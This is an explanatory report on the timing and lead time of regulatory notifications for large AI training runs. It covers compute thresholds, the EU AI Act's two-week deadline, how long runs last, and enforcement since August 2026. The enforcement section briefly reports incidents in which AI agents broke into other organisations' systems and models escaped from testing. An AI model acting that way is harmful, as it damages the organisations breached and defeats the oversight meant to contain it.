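# Timing and lead time of notifications for large AI training runs

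## What a training-run notification is and why its date matters

A training-run notification is an AI developer's report to an outside party about a large training run, the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The run may be planned, under way, or finished. Such reports are a recent idea. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalls that states used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post announcing it.

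Some governments have since made reporting a legal duty. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the largest runs to the government, until President Trump revoked it on taking office. In the European Union, the AI Act's duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has enforced it since August 2026, with fines if necessary, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a draft treaty under which states would report runs to an international body before the runs begin.

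These schemes differ in who reports, what they report, and when the report is due. The due date largely determines what the recipient can still do about the run.

### What happens during a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. During training, software sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times on specialised chips.

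The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) divides training into two phases. The first, pretraining, builds general ability from billions or trillions of examples. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model through further training on narrower data or through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so the end of training is less clearly defined than the start of pretraining.

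During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other data the software needs to resume from that point. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes checkpoints as the main safeguard against hardware failure in large runs, since engineers can reload the latest copy and lose little work. Failures are common enough to make this essential. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained on about 16,000 chips for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours, which comes to some 460 interruptions.

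Inspectors can also test a checkpoint while the run continues, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues obliges states to hand checkpoints over on request. After the authorities halt a run, the developer still has the last checkpoint and can resume training from it unless someone prevents that.

### Why the rules count computation

A reporting duty needs a test for which runs are large enough to matter, and most existing rules count the arithmetic operations a run performs, each of which is one FLOP. The total is usually called *compute*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would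 need roughly 4,100 such chips running for 90 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Real chips fall short of their top speed, so the true number would be higher.

That figure, 10<sup>25</sup>, is the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value gets more scrutiny. The Biden order set the value at 10<sup>26</sup>. Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the race to superintelligence altogether, would ban most training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require reports from 10<sup>22</sup> upwards.

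Heim and Koessler defend counting operations as a first filter for risk, not a direct measure of danger. More computation tends to yield a more capable model, companies can calculate the total easily, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. For the timing of notices, what matters most is that developers can estimate the total before training starts. Heim and Koessler grant that tests of what a model can do would be a better guide to risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. A notice due before training therefore has to rest on planned inputs, and computation is the most convenient of these.

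The AI Act's preamble points out that developers can tell before a training run ends whether it will cross the compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing resources up front (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 112*).

The filter leaks, however. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four ways to obtain a highly capable model while staying under a threshold:

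- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation when the model is in use, which adds no training at all

A run that stays under the threshold produces no notice on any date, and better timing cannot repair that.

There is also a dispute over what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because post-training usually adds only about 1% to the total. The AI Act's preamble includes post-training and the generation of synthetic data. Post-training's share may be rising. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate of about 20% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The choice affects dates as well as totals, because a run that includes post-training ends later and may also cross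 the threshold later.

### Telling an authority and asking its permission

A developer that must give notification informs the recipient and may carry on, while one that needs approval must wait for the recipient's consent. The paperwork can be identical, but the two schemes place the burden of delay on different parties. A slow regulator leaves the developer's chips idle under an approval scheme, whereas training goes ahead under a notification scheme.

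Under the EU's notification scheme, *Article 52* requires a developer whose model meets the threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it or of learning that it will. The article does not require the developer to wait for a reply before starting training. The developer may argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject that argument, but the outcome only affects which obligations apply to the model.

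*Certified Safe* (2024) sketches an approval scheme in which the regulator and the company consult and then agree a plan for safe and secure training before training begins. A second decision, after training, governs release. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues combines advance notice with approval. States report a run in advance, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve it in writing before it starts. The draft's article on training sets no minimum number of days for the report, but one is hardly necessary, because the run cannot start without both approvals. Timing becomes critical again once training is under way, because the run then continues until someone acts. The treaty body may order a pause if monitoring finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

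The proposals include four kinds of recipient, each able to use a notice differently. A home regulator, such as the Commission for models on the EU market, can demand information and impose penalties. A treaty body would receive notices from many states and send inspectors. A rival state has no authority over a foreign company, but it can protest, bargain or speed up its own work. Scher and colleagues would have the treaty body pass information about declared runs to both the United States and China so that each can check the other independently. The fourth recipient is the public. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but the list covers models, not runs in progress.

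Belfield weighs what to tell the public and what to share only with governments. The expected start and end dates of a run would help safety institutes reserve staff for testing, and help schools and job centres prepare for the model's effects. But competitors could use the same dates to guess when the model will be released, and might change their own plans to release first. An early public notice can therefore increase the competition it was meant to reduce, which is a reason to send the earliest and most detailed notices only to governments.

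### Four dates and one inequality

A developer may have to give notice at four points. It files a *notice of intent* before training begins, based on its plans, and a *start notice* when training begins. It files a *milestone report* during training, when the run reaches a set amount of computation, the model reaches a set capability, or a set date arrives. It files a *completion report* after training ends, whether or not it has released or deployed the model.

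Three quantities are enough to compare them. Lead time, *a*, is the time from receipt of the notice to the start of training, and it is negative if training has already begun. Run length, *L*, is the time from the start of training to its end. Response time, *r*, is the time from receipt of the notice until action takes effect. It covers reading the notice, checking it, deciding what to do, issuing an order and getting the developer to comply.

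Count days from the start of training, so that the run begins on day 0 and ends on day *L*. The notice arrives on day −*a*, and action takes effect *r* days later, on day *r* − *a*. That day falls no later than the end of the run only if *r* − *a* ≤ *L*, or

*r* ≤ *a* + *L*.

The right-hand side is the time left. Preventing the run from starting at all is harder, and needs *r* ≤ *a*.

Take a run of 90 days, and suppose that the authority needs 30 days to respond.

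| Notice | Arrives | Lead time *a* (days) | Time left *a* + *L* (days) | A 30-day response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | 60 days before the start | 60 | 150 | 30 days before the start |
| Start notice | Day 0 | 0 | 90 | Day 30 |
| Milestone report | Day 45 | −45 | 45 | Day 75 |
| Completion report | Day 90 | −90 | 0 | 30 days after the end |

Three of the four notices satisfy the inequality, but they leave the authority very different amounts of training to stop. If the computation proceeds at an even pace, the notice of intent lets the authority act before any training has happened. With a start notice, the developer has done a third of the training by the time the order takes effect. With the report on day 45, it has done five-sixths and holds a checkpoint trained to that point. Satisfying the inequality means only that the order takes effect before training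 ends or, at exact equality, just as it ends.

The inequality can also be used to calculate the latest useful date for a notice from what the authority needs. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its testing equipment and assign experts. It must receive notice by day 62 of a 90-day run to be ready when the run ends, or about three weeks before the run starts if it wants to test checkpoints from the first week.

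A completion report comes too late for a regulator to affect training, but the regulator may still have time to examine the model and, where the law allows, delay its release. The model already exists by then, which matters most to people who worry about theft of the weights or risky use inside the company.

### More time or better information

Notifying regulators as early as possible would give them the most time for review, but the notice would describe only plans. Erben and colleagues show this trade-off between time and certainty in a table of six possible notification points, from the planning of infrastructure to the end of training. A company that is still designing its model knows roughly how many chips it will have, but it may still change the size of the model or the amount of data, or drop the project. By the last day of training, it knows the total computation and there is a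 finished model to test.

The developer doesn't have some of the missing information either. Belfield notes that even the best forecasts of a model's abilities from computation, data and training time can fail, and that surprises can happen mid-run. A notice of intent can give the run's size, location and schedule, but it can give only a prediction of what the model will be able to do, which is what regulators care about most.

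The uncertainty matters more when a regulator receives more notices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year. A regulator could handle a few notices about runs that later shrink or never happen. A lower threshold would cover more runs. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by dates up to August 2026, and their range was 25 to 2,007. Near the top of that range, speculative notices would overwhelm the staff who have to read them.

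A later report can correct a wrong estimate in an early notice, but time lost while training runs without notice cannot be recovered. This favours an early notice with updates over a single late one, at least where the early notice can stay confidential.

Lead time and run length have an obvious meaning only if a run has a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and computation accumulates with no clear start. They suggest that developers instead give notice when they commit to a programme of training that they expect to cross the threshold within a fixed period.

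## How long training takes and how soon it crosses a reporting threshold

An authority notified at the start of a training run has only the length of the run, *L*, to act. The developer largely sets that length when it decides how many chips to use. That decision also determines how soon the run crosses a compute threshold, which matters where crossing the threshold triggers the duty to report.

### From chips to days

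The computation in a run follows from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *p* × *L* × *u*

*C* is the training computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *L* is the run length in seconds. The share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, *u*, is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

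Erben and colleagues call this the hardware-based method. They propose that developers report its inputs and also calculate the total from the model's size and design. A large gap between the two results would suggest a false or careless report.

A run crosses a threshold Θ at time *t* = Θ / (*N* × *p* × *u*), found by substituting Θ for *C* and solving for the duration. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second (about three times that of the A100) and running at 40% of peak, together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. They pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The table repeats the calculation for a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3 405B, and for one ten times larger than the example.

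| Chips | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Total after 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 18 days | 181 days | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

On these assumptions, Llama's 54-day run would have crossed the EU threshold a third of the way through. A cluster of a million chips would cross it before the end of the first working day. Both of the larger clusters would cross the threshold in less than the two weeks the EU allows for notification.

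If a run proceeds at an even pace, it crosses the threshold after a fraction Θ / *C* of its duration, so larger runs cross a fixed threshold proportionally earlier. Training computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At fourfold growth, if one year's largest run crosses the threshold at its midpoint, the next year's crosses it an eighth of the way through, and the following year's a thirty-second of the way through. A report due at the crossing then becomes, in effect, a notice that the run has started, even if the rule stays the same.

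Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, mainly because the current one covers too many models. They also suggest a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. A run using as much compute as the largest would always cross that threshold a tenth of the way through, or on day 9 of a 90-day run.

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Software adjusts the model's weights in steps, and each step must wait for the one before it. To use more chips, the developer must feed more examples into each step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, explains that the extra examples bring diminishing returns beyond a "critical batch size". The million-chip row therefore assumes a run large enough to use all those chips well. Below the critical batch size, developers have had room to speed up training by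 adding chips. In an article on GPT-5, Epoch AI noted that growth in training computation had slowed while companies kept building data centres, which left more chips available relative to the size of a run.

### How long runs last

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for notable models of all kinds has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, when some runs took a day. It finds faster growth for frontier language models, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest when they came out.

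Most public figures for the length of the largest training runs of 2026 are outsiders' estimates. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives the usual range as three to four months and finds it consistent with the five to six months between two recent OpenAI base models. That is well below Epoch AI's trend line, which reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 and so implies roughly seven months at the end of 2026. Release dates cannot show which estimate is right, because weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement, as Epoch AI notes in a study of chip lifespans. A regulator planning around a 90-day run is using the short end of these estimates, which is appropriately cautious because the rule has to work for short runs too.

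Post-training adds to the total time. If it takes 20% of the total computation, the share estimated for DeepSeek-R1, and runs on the same chips at the same rate, a 90-day pretraining run becomes a run of about 112 days. If it takes half, the run lasts 180 days. The developers of leading closed models seldom publish the split, and it may well have changed since DeepSeek-R1. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, infers from OpenAI's published data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but this doesn't show how much of the computation went to post-training.

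Much of the work on a model also happens before day 0. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the run that produces a named model as the last step of a long exploration. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. If the notice is tied to the final run, *L* excludes this earlier work, even though an authority that saw it could often guess what was coming.

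### Why very long runs don't pay

There is an economic argument that runs will not keep lengthening. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who must finish by a deadline *T* and has to choose a starting time *S*. Starting early gives more days of training, and waiting gives better chips for the same money. Let the computation that a dollar buys per unit of time grow as *H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, where *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of three times a year, for example, means *g* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The run then yields, per dollar,

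*F* = *H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*).

Differentiating with respect to *S* gives *H*(*S*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1], which is zero when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. The best run length is therefore

*L* = 1/*g*.

Delaying the start by a day improves all the remaining computation by a fraction *g*/365 but shortens the run by a day. When *L* is longer than 1/*g* years, the improvement outweighs the lost day, so a rival who starts later overtakes the developer who started first.

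Other things improve during the wait too. Algorithms get more efficient and budgets rise, and if the developer has to commit to both at the start, their growth rates simply add to that of hardware:

*L* = 1 / (*g*<sub>hardware</sub> + *g*<sub>algorithms</sub> + *g*<sub>spending</sub>).

Epoch AI now estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, which sum to 1.40, so the bound is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If spending also grows by a factor of, say, 3.5 a year, the sum rises to 2.65 and the bound drops to about 4.5 months.

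Which of the two figures applies depends on what a developer can change during a run. Epoch AI leaves spending out because a company can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress, and so has less reason to wait for a bigger budget. But a calculation that Sevilla and colleagues added to their article in May 2026 shows that spending still matters if the developer adds chips as money comes in but keeps the algorithms it started with. Many of the chips are then added later in the run and use outdated algorithms, so the developer still has a reason to start later. The table applies the same formulas to both sets of rates, again with spending growing 3.5 times a year in the newer set.

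| What improves while the developer waits | Bound at 2022 rates (months) | Bound at newer rates (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 42.6 | 40 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 14.6 | 8.6 |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending, with chips added during the run | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending, with all chips bought at the start | 6.5 | 4.5 |

These are upper limits, and the argument allows for much shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents chips has a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on a great many of them. The bound therefore limits how much time a start notice can give an authority, but doesn't guarantee any minimum.

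### Do developers behave this way?

The evidence suggests that developers mostly don't decide how long to train by weighing training time against better hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023) examines 95 runs of known length. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeds the tightest theoretical limit at the time (5.4 months) but not the others. If developers were trading time against better hardware, they would train on new chips, but the average run used a chip design 2.54 years old and got about half the computation per dollar that the best available chips offered. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, so developers could have gained by training for longer still. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the author that hardware and software advances are too hard to predict to plan around.

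The author is more than 95% confident that the model does not accurately describe past decisions, but still finds its bounds plausible. The author proposes a rough ceiling of six months on the length of training runs before 2030.

Old chips remain common at the frontier. Among designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. This has a limited effect on the bound, because hardware is now the smallest term in the sum, and removing it raises the bound only from 8.6 months to 10.9. The point about unpredictable algorithms is more serious, because algorithms now make up most of the sum, and a developer who adopts a new method halfway through a run had less reason to delay the run for it.

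Sevilla and colleagues' model doesn't require companies to optimise the length of their runs, because those whose runs are far from the best length will fall behind those whose runs happen to be close to it. This reasoning can help forecast which companies will lead over several years. It is much less reliable for predicting how long the next reported run will last, so a regulator would do better to ask each developer for its planned end date.

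### Faster progress in 2026

Because *L* is the inverse of a growth rate, faster progress shortens it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss so that developers could use it in setting shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

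The evaluation organisation METR then analysed the figures, which cover 13 models tested on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model gave to the correct next word fragment rose by about 2% a year at first, and then by about 17% a year.

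The bound needs the gain in ability per unit of computation, so multiplying its rate of algorithmic growth by seven would be a mistake. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computation each model used, as Raschka notes, and some of the drop in loss may come from larger runs. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of delayed research gains at once. If so, the steep line is partly a catch-up and will not last. Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. Loss also misses the reinforcement-learning stage altogether, as Anthropic's chief science officer observes in publishing his own company's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

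A doubling is easier to defend. METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the results as showing that overall progress is twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the doubling applies to algorithms, their yearly improvement rises from 3-fold to 9-fold. The 8.6-month bound then falls to 4.8 months, and the 4.5-month bound to 3.2. If an acceleration of that size lasted, even today's three- to four-month runs would be long relative to these bounds.

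### The same ability in fewer days

Better algorithms also shorten the training run a developer needs to reach a given ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might measure it. If a 2026 model takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> to match it, the new algorithms are about three times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three published estimates of the real rate, which range from about 3× to 4× per year. Davidson mentions rumours of 10×.

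With threefold progress each year, a model that takes 90 days to train this year takes 30 days next year on the same cluster, and 10 days the year after. If an authority needs 30 days to respond and is notified when training starts, its order takes effect this year with two-thirds of the run left. Next year the order takes effect just as the run ends, and the year after that, 20 days too late. To stop the run at the one-third mark each time, the authority would need notice 20 days before the start next year and about 27 days before it the year after. As the run length *L* approaches zero, the required lead time approaches the full 30-day response time.

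However, leading developers have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of shorter runs, according to Erben and colleagues, so the short run is more likely to come from a company or state that is catching up. A follower training a small model would also gain less from the new methods than the leader did, because some of them work best at large scale. In Davidson's example, the 2026 algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient when used at the smaller 2025 scale, which would cut the 90-day run to 36 days instead of 30.

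A developer that later matches the leader's abilities may not have to report at all. Barnett (2025) lists more computation and more efficient algorithms as separate ways to raise a model's abilities, and a compute threshold measures only the first. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today will take less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below the EU's threshold. The draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> would cover training runs for the same ability for about eight years.

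## Notice of intent before training

To give useful notice before training begins, a developer must know what it will train. For a frontier model, the developer works this out gradually, over as much as a year.

### What a developer knows, and when

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a frontier model into six "knowledge points", any of which could be the date for a notice. The timings are approximate because companies rarely publish their planning, and the researchers had to infer much of it. The last column adds 90 days for the training run to each lead time, treating a lead time of "days" as three days.

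| Point | When | What the developer knows | Certainty about computation | Time left (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate model size, the most computation it could have | Very low | 180–455 |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough size, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Low | 120–180 |
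| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | Fairly high | 104–132 |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, training software | High | 93–104 |
| Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual chip use | High | 90 |
| Training completion | After the full run, typically 2–6 months | Final total | Complete | 0 |

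An authority notified during infrastructure planning would learn how much computation a company could use, but little about what it will train. That is still enough to start hiring staff or buying testing equipment.

During architectural design, the developer decides roughly how many weights the model will have and how much data it will see. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), so these two numbers give a first estimate of the computation. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the number of weights and the number of tokens could each still change by a factor of 1.5 either way, the total could be anywhere from 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

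Scaling experiments narrow that range. The developer trains small versions of the model, uses the results to choose settings for the full run, and measures how efficiently the software uses the chips. At resource commitment, it fixes the configuration and reserves the chips, but most of the spending on computation is still to come.

### Is the commitment of resources early enough?

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give the first notice when they commit resources to a training run. Developers can then provide a reliable figure, and the authority receives it before the main expense. Developers would report again when training is complete and when the model is final.

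The first notice could be quite detailed, because by this point the developer knows which chips it has assigned to each phase, what share of their peak speed it expects to achieve, the shortest and longest durations it has planned for, and the milestones. Erben and colleagues point to Meta's published account of training Llama 3 as a model for much of this documentation, although Meta left out the timetable.

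They are less consistent about how much warning such a notice would give. Their table puts resource commitment between a few days and two weeks before training. Elsewhere they estimate that one to three weeks before pretraining, developers are typically sure they will cross the threshold, and in their recommendation, companies finalise the allocation of computing resources three to four weeks before. If an authority needs 30 days to respond, its order would take effect on day 27 of training with three days' warning and on day 2 with 28 days' warning, too late in both cases to stop the run from starting.

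A regulator that needs four weeks to prepare tests and gets three days' warning would be ready on day 25 of the run, in good time to test the finished model but too late for the earliest checkpoints. Notice given when resources are committed therefore leaves enough time to plan tests, but not to decide whether the run should begin, unless the authority can decide within days.

The argument for waiting until then is that the developer will be more certain of its compute total, but this argument is weak for the largest runs. Early notice is most practical for these runs, and regulators most want to hear from their developers. The developer in the example above doesn't know its total to within a factor of two, but even its lowest estimate is five times the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so it could report one to three months ahead that the run will cross the threshold. A smaller company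 planning to train a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens has a central estimate of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and, with the same uncertainty, a range of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That company needs the results of its scaling experiments before it can say whether the rule applies.

Erben and colleagues note that a developer who adds a large amount of post-training to an existing model has no new architecture to design and may need fewer experiments, so planning that would otherwise take weeks can be much shorter. A rule tied to a planning stage would then give little warning. A minimum notice period, such as 30 days before training starts, would keep the lead time fixed, but a developer who was ready sooner would have to wait. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day. The real cost would probably be lower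 because the chips could do other work in the meantime. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a minority of companies' research computing.

### Article 52 and the Commission's guidelines

The EU has no minimum notice period. Article 52(1) of the AI Act sets a deadline instead, requiring notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks", according to the European Commission's consolidated text. Two events can start this period, but only one of them, learning that the model will meet the threshold, can lead to a notice before training.

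The timing of the notification then depends on when a developer "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tie this to the planning of the run. Developers should estimate the model's total training computation before starting the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they have two weeks to notify. If it is below, they must keep tracking actual and expected computation, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total is going to cross the threshold.

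The Commission's test is whether a developer can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, so the developer does not need to be certain. The guidelines attach no probability to "reasonably likely", and Erben and colleagues wanted clearer standards for what counts as reasonable certainty. The smaller company in the example above, with a range that straddles the threshold, would have to judge for itself whether it meets the test.

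The notice can be short. It should give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The guidelines do not list the start date, end date or location of the chips among its contents, so the Commission could receive a complete notice without learning how much time it has left.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the European Commission (2025), the guidelines drew on the work of the same group of experts as the study by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues want the notice before training, while the guidelines require only the estimate by then.

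### A lawful notice on day 11

Suppose a developer completes its estimate three days before training starts. It has two weeks to notify, so it can lawfully wait until day 11 of the run. By then, the 100,000-chip cluster from the previous section would have performed 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly four times the threshold and about an eighth of its 90-day total. The lead time is −11 days, and the time left is 79 days. A response that takes 30 days would take effect on day 41, with the run 46% complete. If the developer had notified on the day it made the estimate, the response would have taken effect on day 27, with the run 30% complete.

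In general, if the developer makes its estimate *e* days before the start, the latest lawful notice has a lead time of

*a* = *e* − 14.

Notice by the start of training is guaranteed only if the developer makes its estimate at least 14 days before training begins. The table applies the formula to the same 90-day run. The last row shows the deadline if the developer had to notify only after crossing the threshold.

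| Two weeks begin | Last day for notice | Time left (days) | 30-day response takes effect | Training completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days before the start | 14 days before the start | 104 | Day 16 | 18% |
| 14 days before the start | Day 0 | 90 | Day 30 | 33% |
| 3 days before the start | Day 11 | 79 | Day 41 | 46% |
| At the crossing, on day 3 | Day 17 | 73 | Day 47 | 52% |

On this cluster, requiring an estimate before training makes the deadline only six days earlier than a rule based on when the run crosses the threshold. The difference is larger on slower clusters. With 16,000 chips, the run crosses the threshold on day 18, so a rule based on the crossing alone would allow notice as late as day 32, three weeks after the estimate rule's deadline of day 11.

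The words "without delay" should prevent some of this waiting, since a developer with a finished notice has no right to hold it for two weeks. But the Commission would have trouble proving when the notice was ready, whereas a fixed deadline is easy to check. The developer also chooses when to make its formal estimate. The guidelines require only that it do so before the run starts, so an estimate made the day before would move the deadline to day 13. The Commission could reply that the developer knew earlier, when it reserved the chips, and for a very large run that would be a strong argument.

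The two weeks matter most for short runs. If better algorithms cut a 90-day run to 10 days, a notice on day 11 would arrive after training had ended. Requiring notice before training starts would prevent this without changing the threshold or the contents of the notice.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A developer that misses the deadline risks a fine. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative, and the extra duties then apply from when the model met the threshold.

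Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers and that the Commission did not publish the full list.

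The Commission then turned to incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He did not mention stopping a training run. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the incidents and of what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these reported steps concerns a late or missing notice.

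Outsiders cannot tell whether developers notify before training, on day 11 or after release. The European Commission says that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that its AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025. It does not say how many notices have arrived or when in training they came. There appears to be no public count, and the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires does not seem to have been published yet.

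The Commission may not be able to check the notices thoroughly either. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If the office is short of staff, its response time *r* grows and it needs earlier notice.

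It is also unclear which runs the duty covers. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that. The Huxiu commentary argues that a powerful model may therefore escape the Act's duties while its developer keeps it in-house. The guidelines, however, expect an estimate and possibly a notice before anything is on the market. They work well enough for a developer that plans to sell its model in the EU, but the duty to give early notice is much less clear for one that intends to use its model only internally or hasn't decided. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation of the agent incidents has raised similar uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

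### What a fuller notice would contain

Belfield starts from a voluntary promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they undertook to assess risks "before and during training" and to share with governments the details they could not publish. Belfield works out what they might share before a run starts. The list includes:

- the expected start and end dates
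- the expected computation in FLOP
- the expected level of ability, and whether it will approach any of the company's own risk thresholds
- a description of the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences
- the location, ownership and size of the computing clusters
- security measures
- plans for monitoring the model during training
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have

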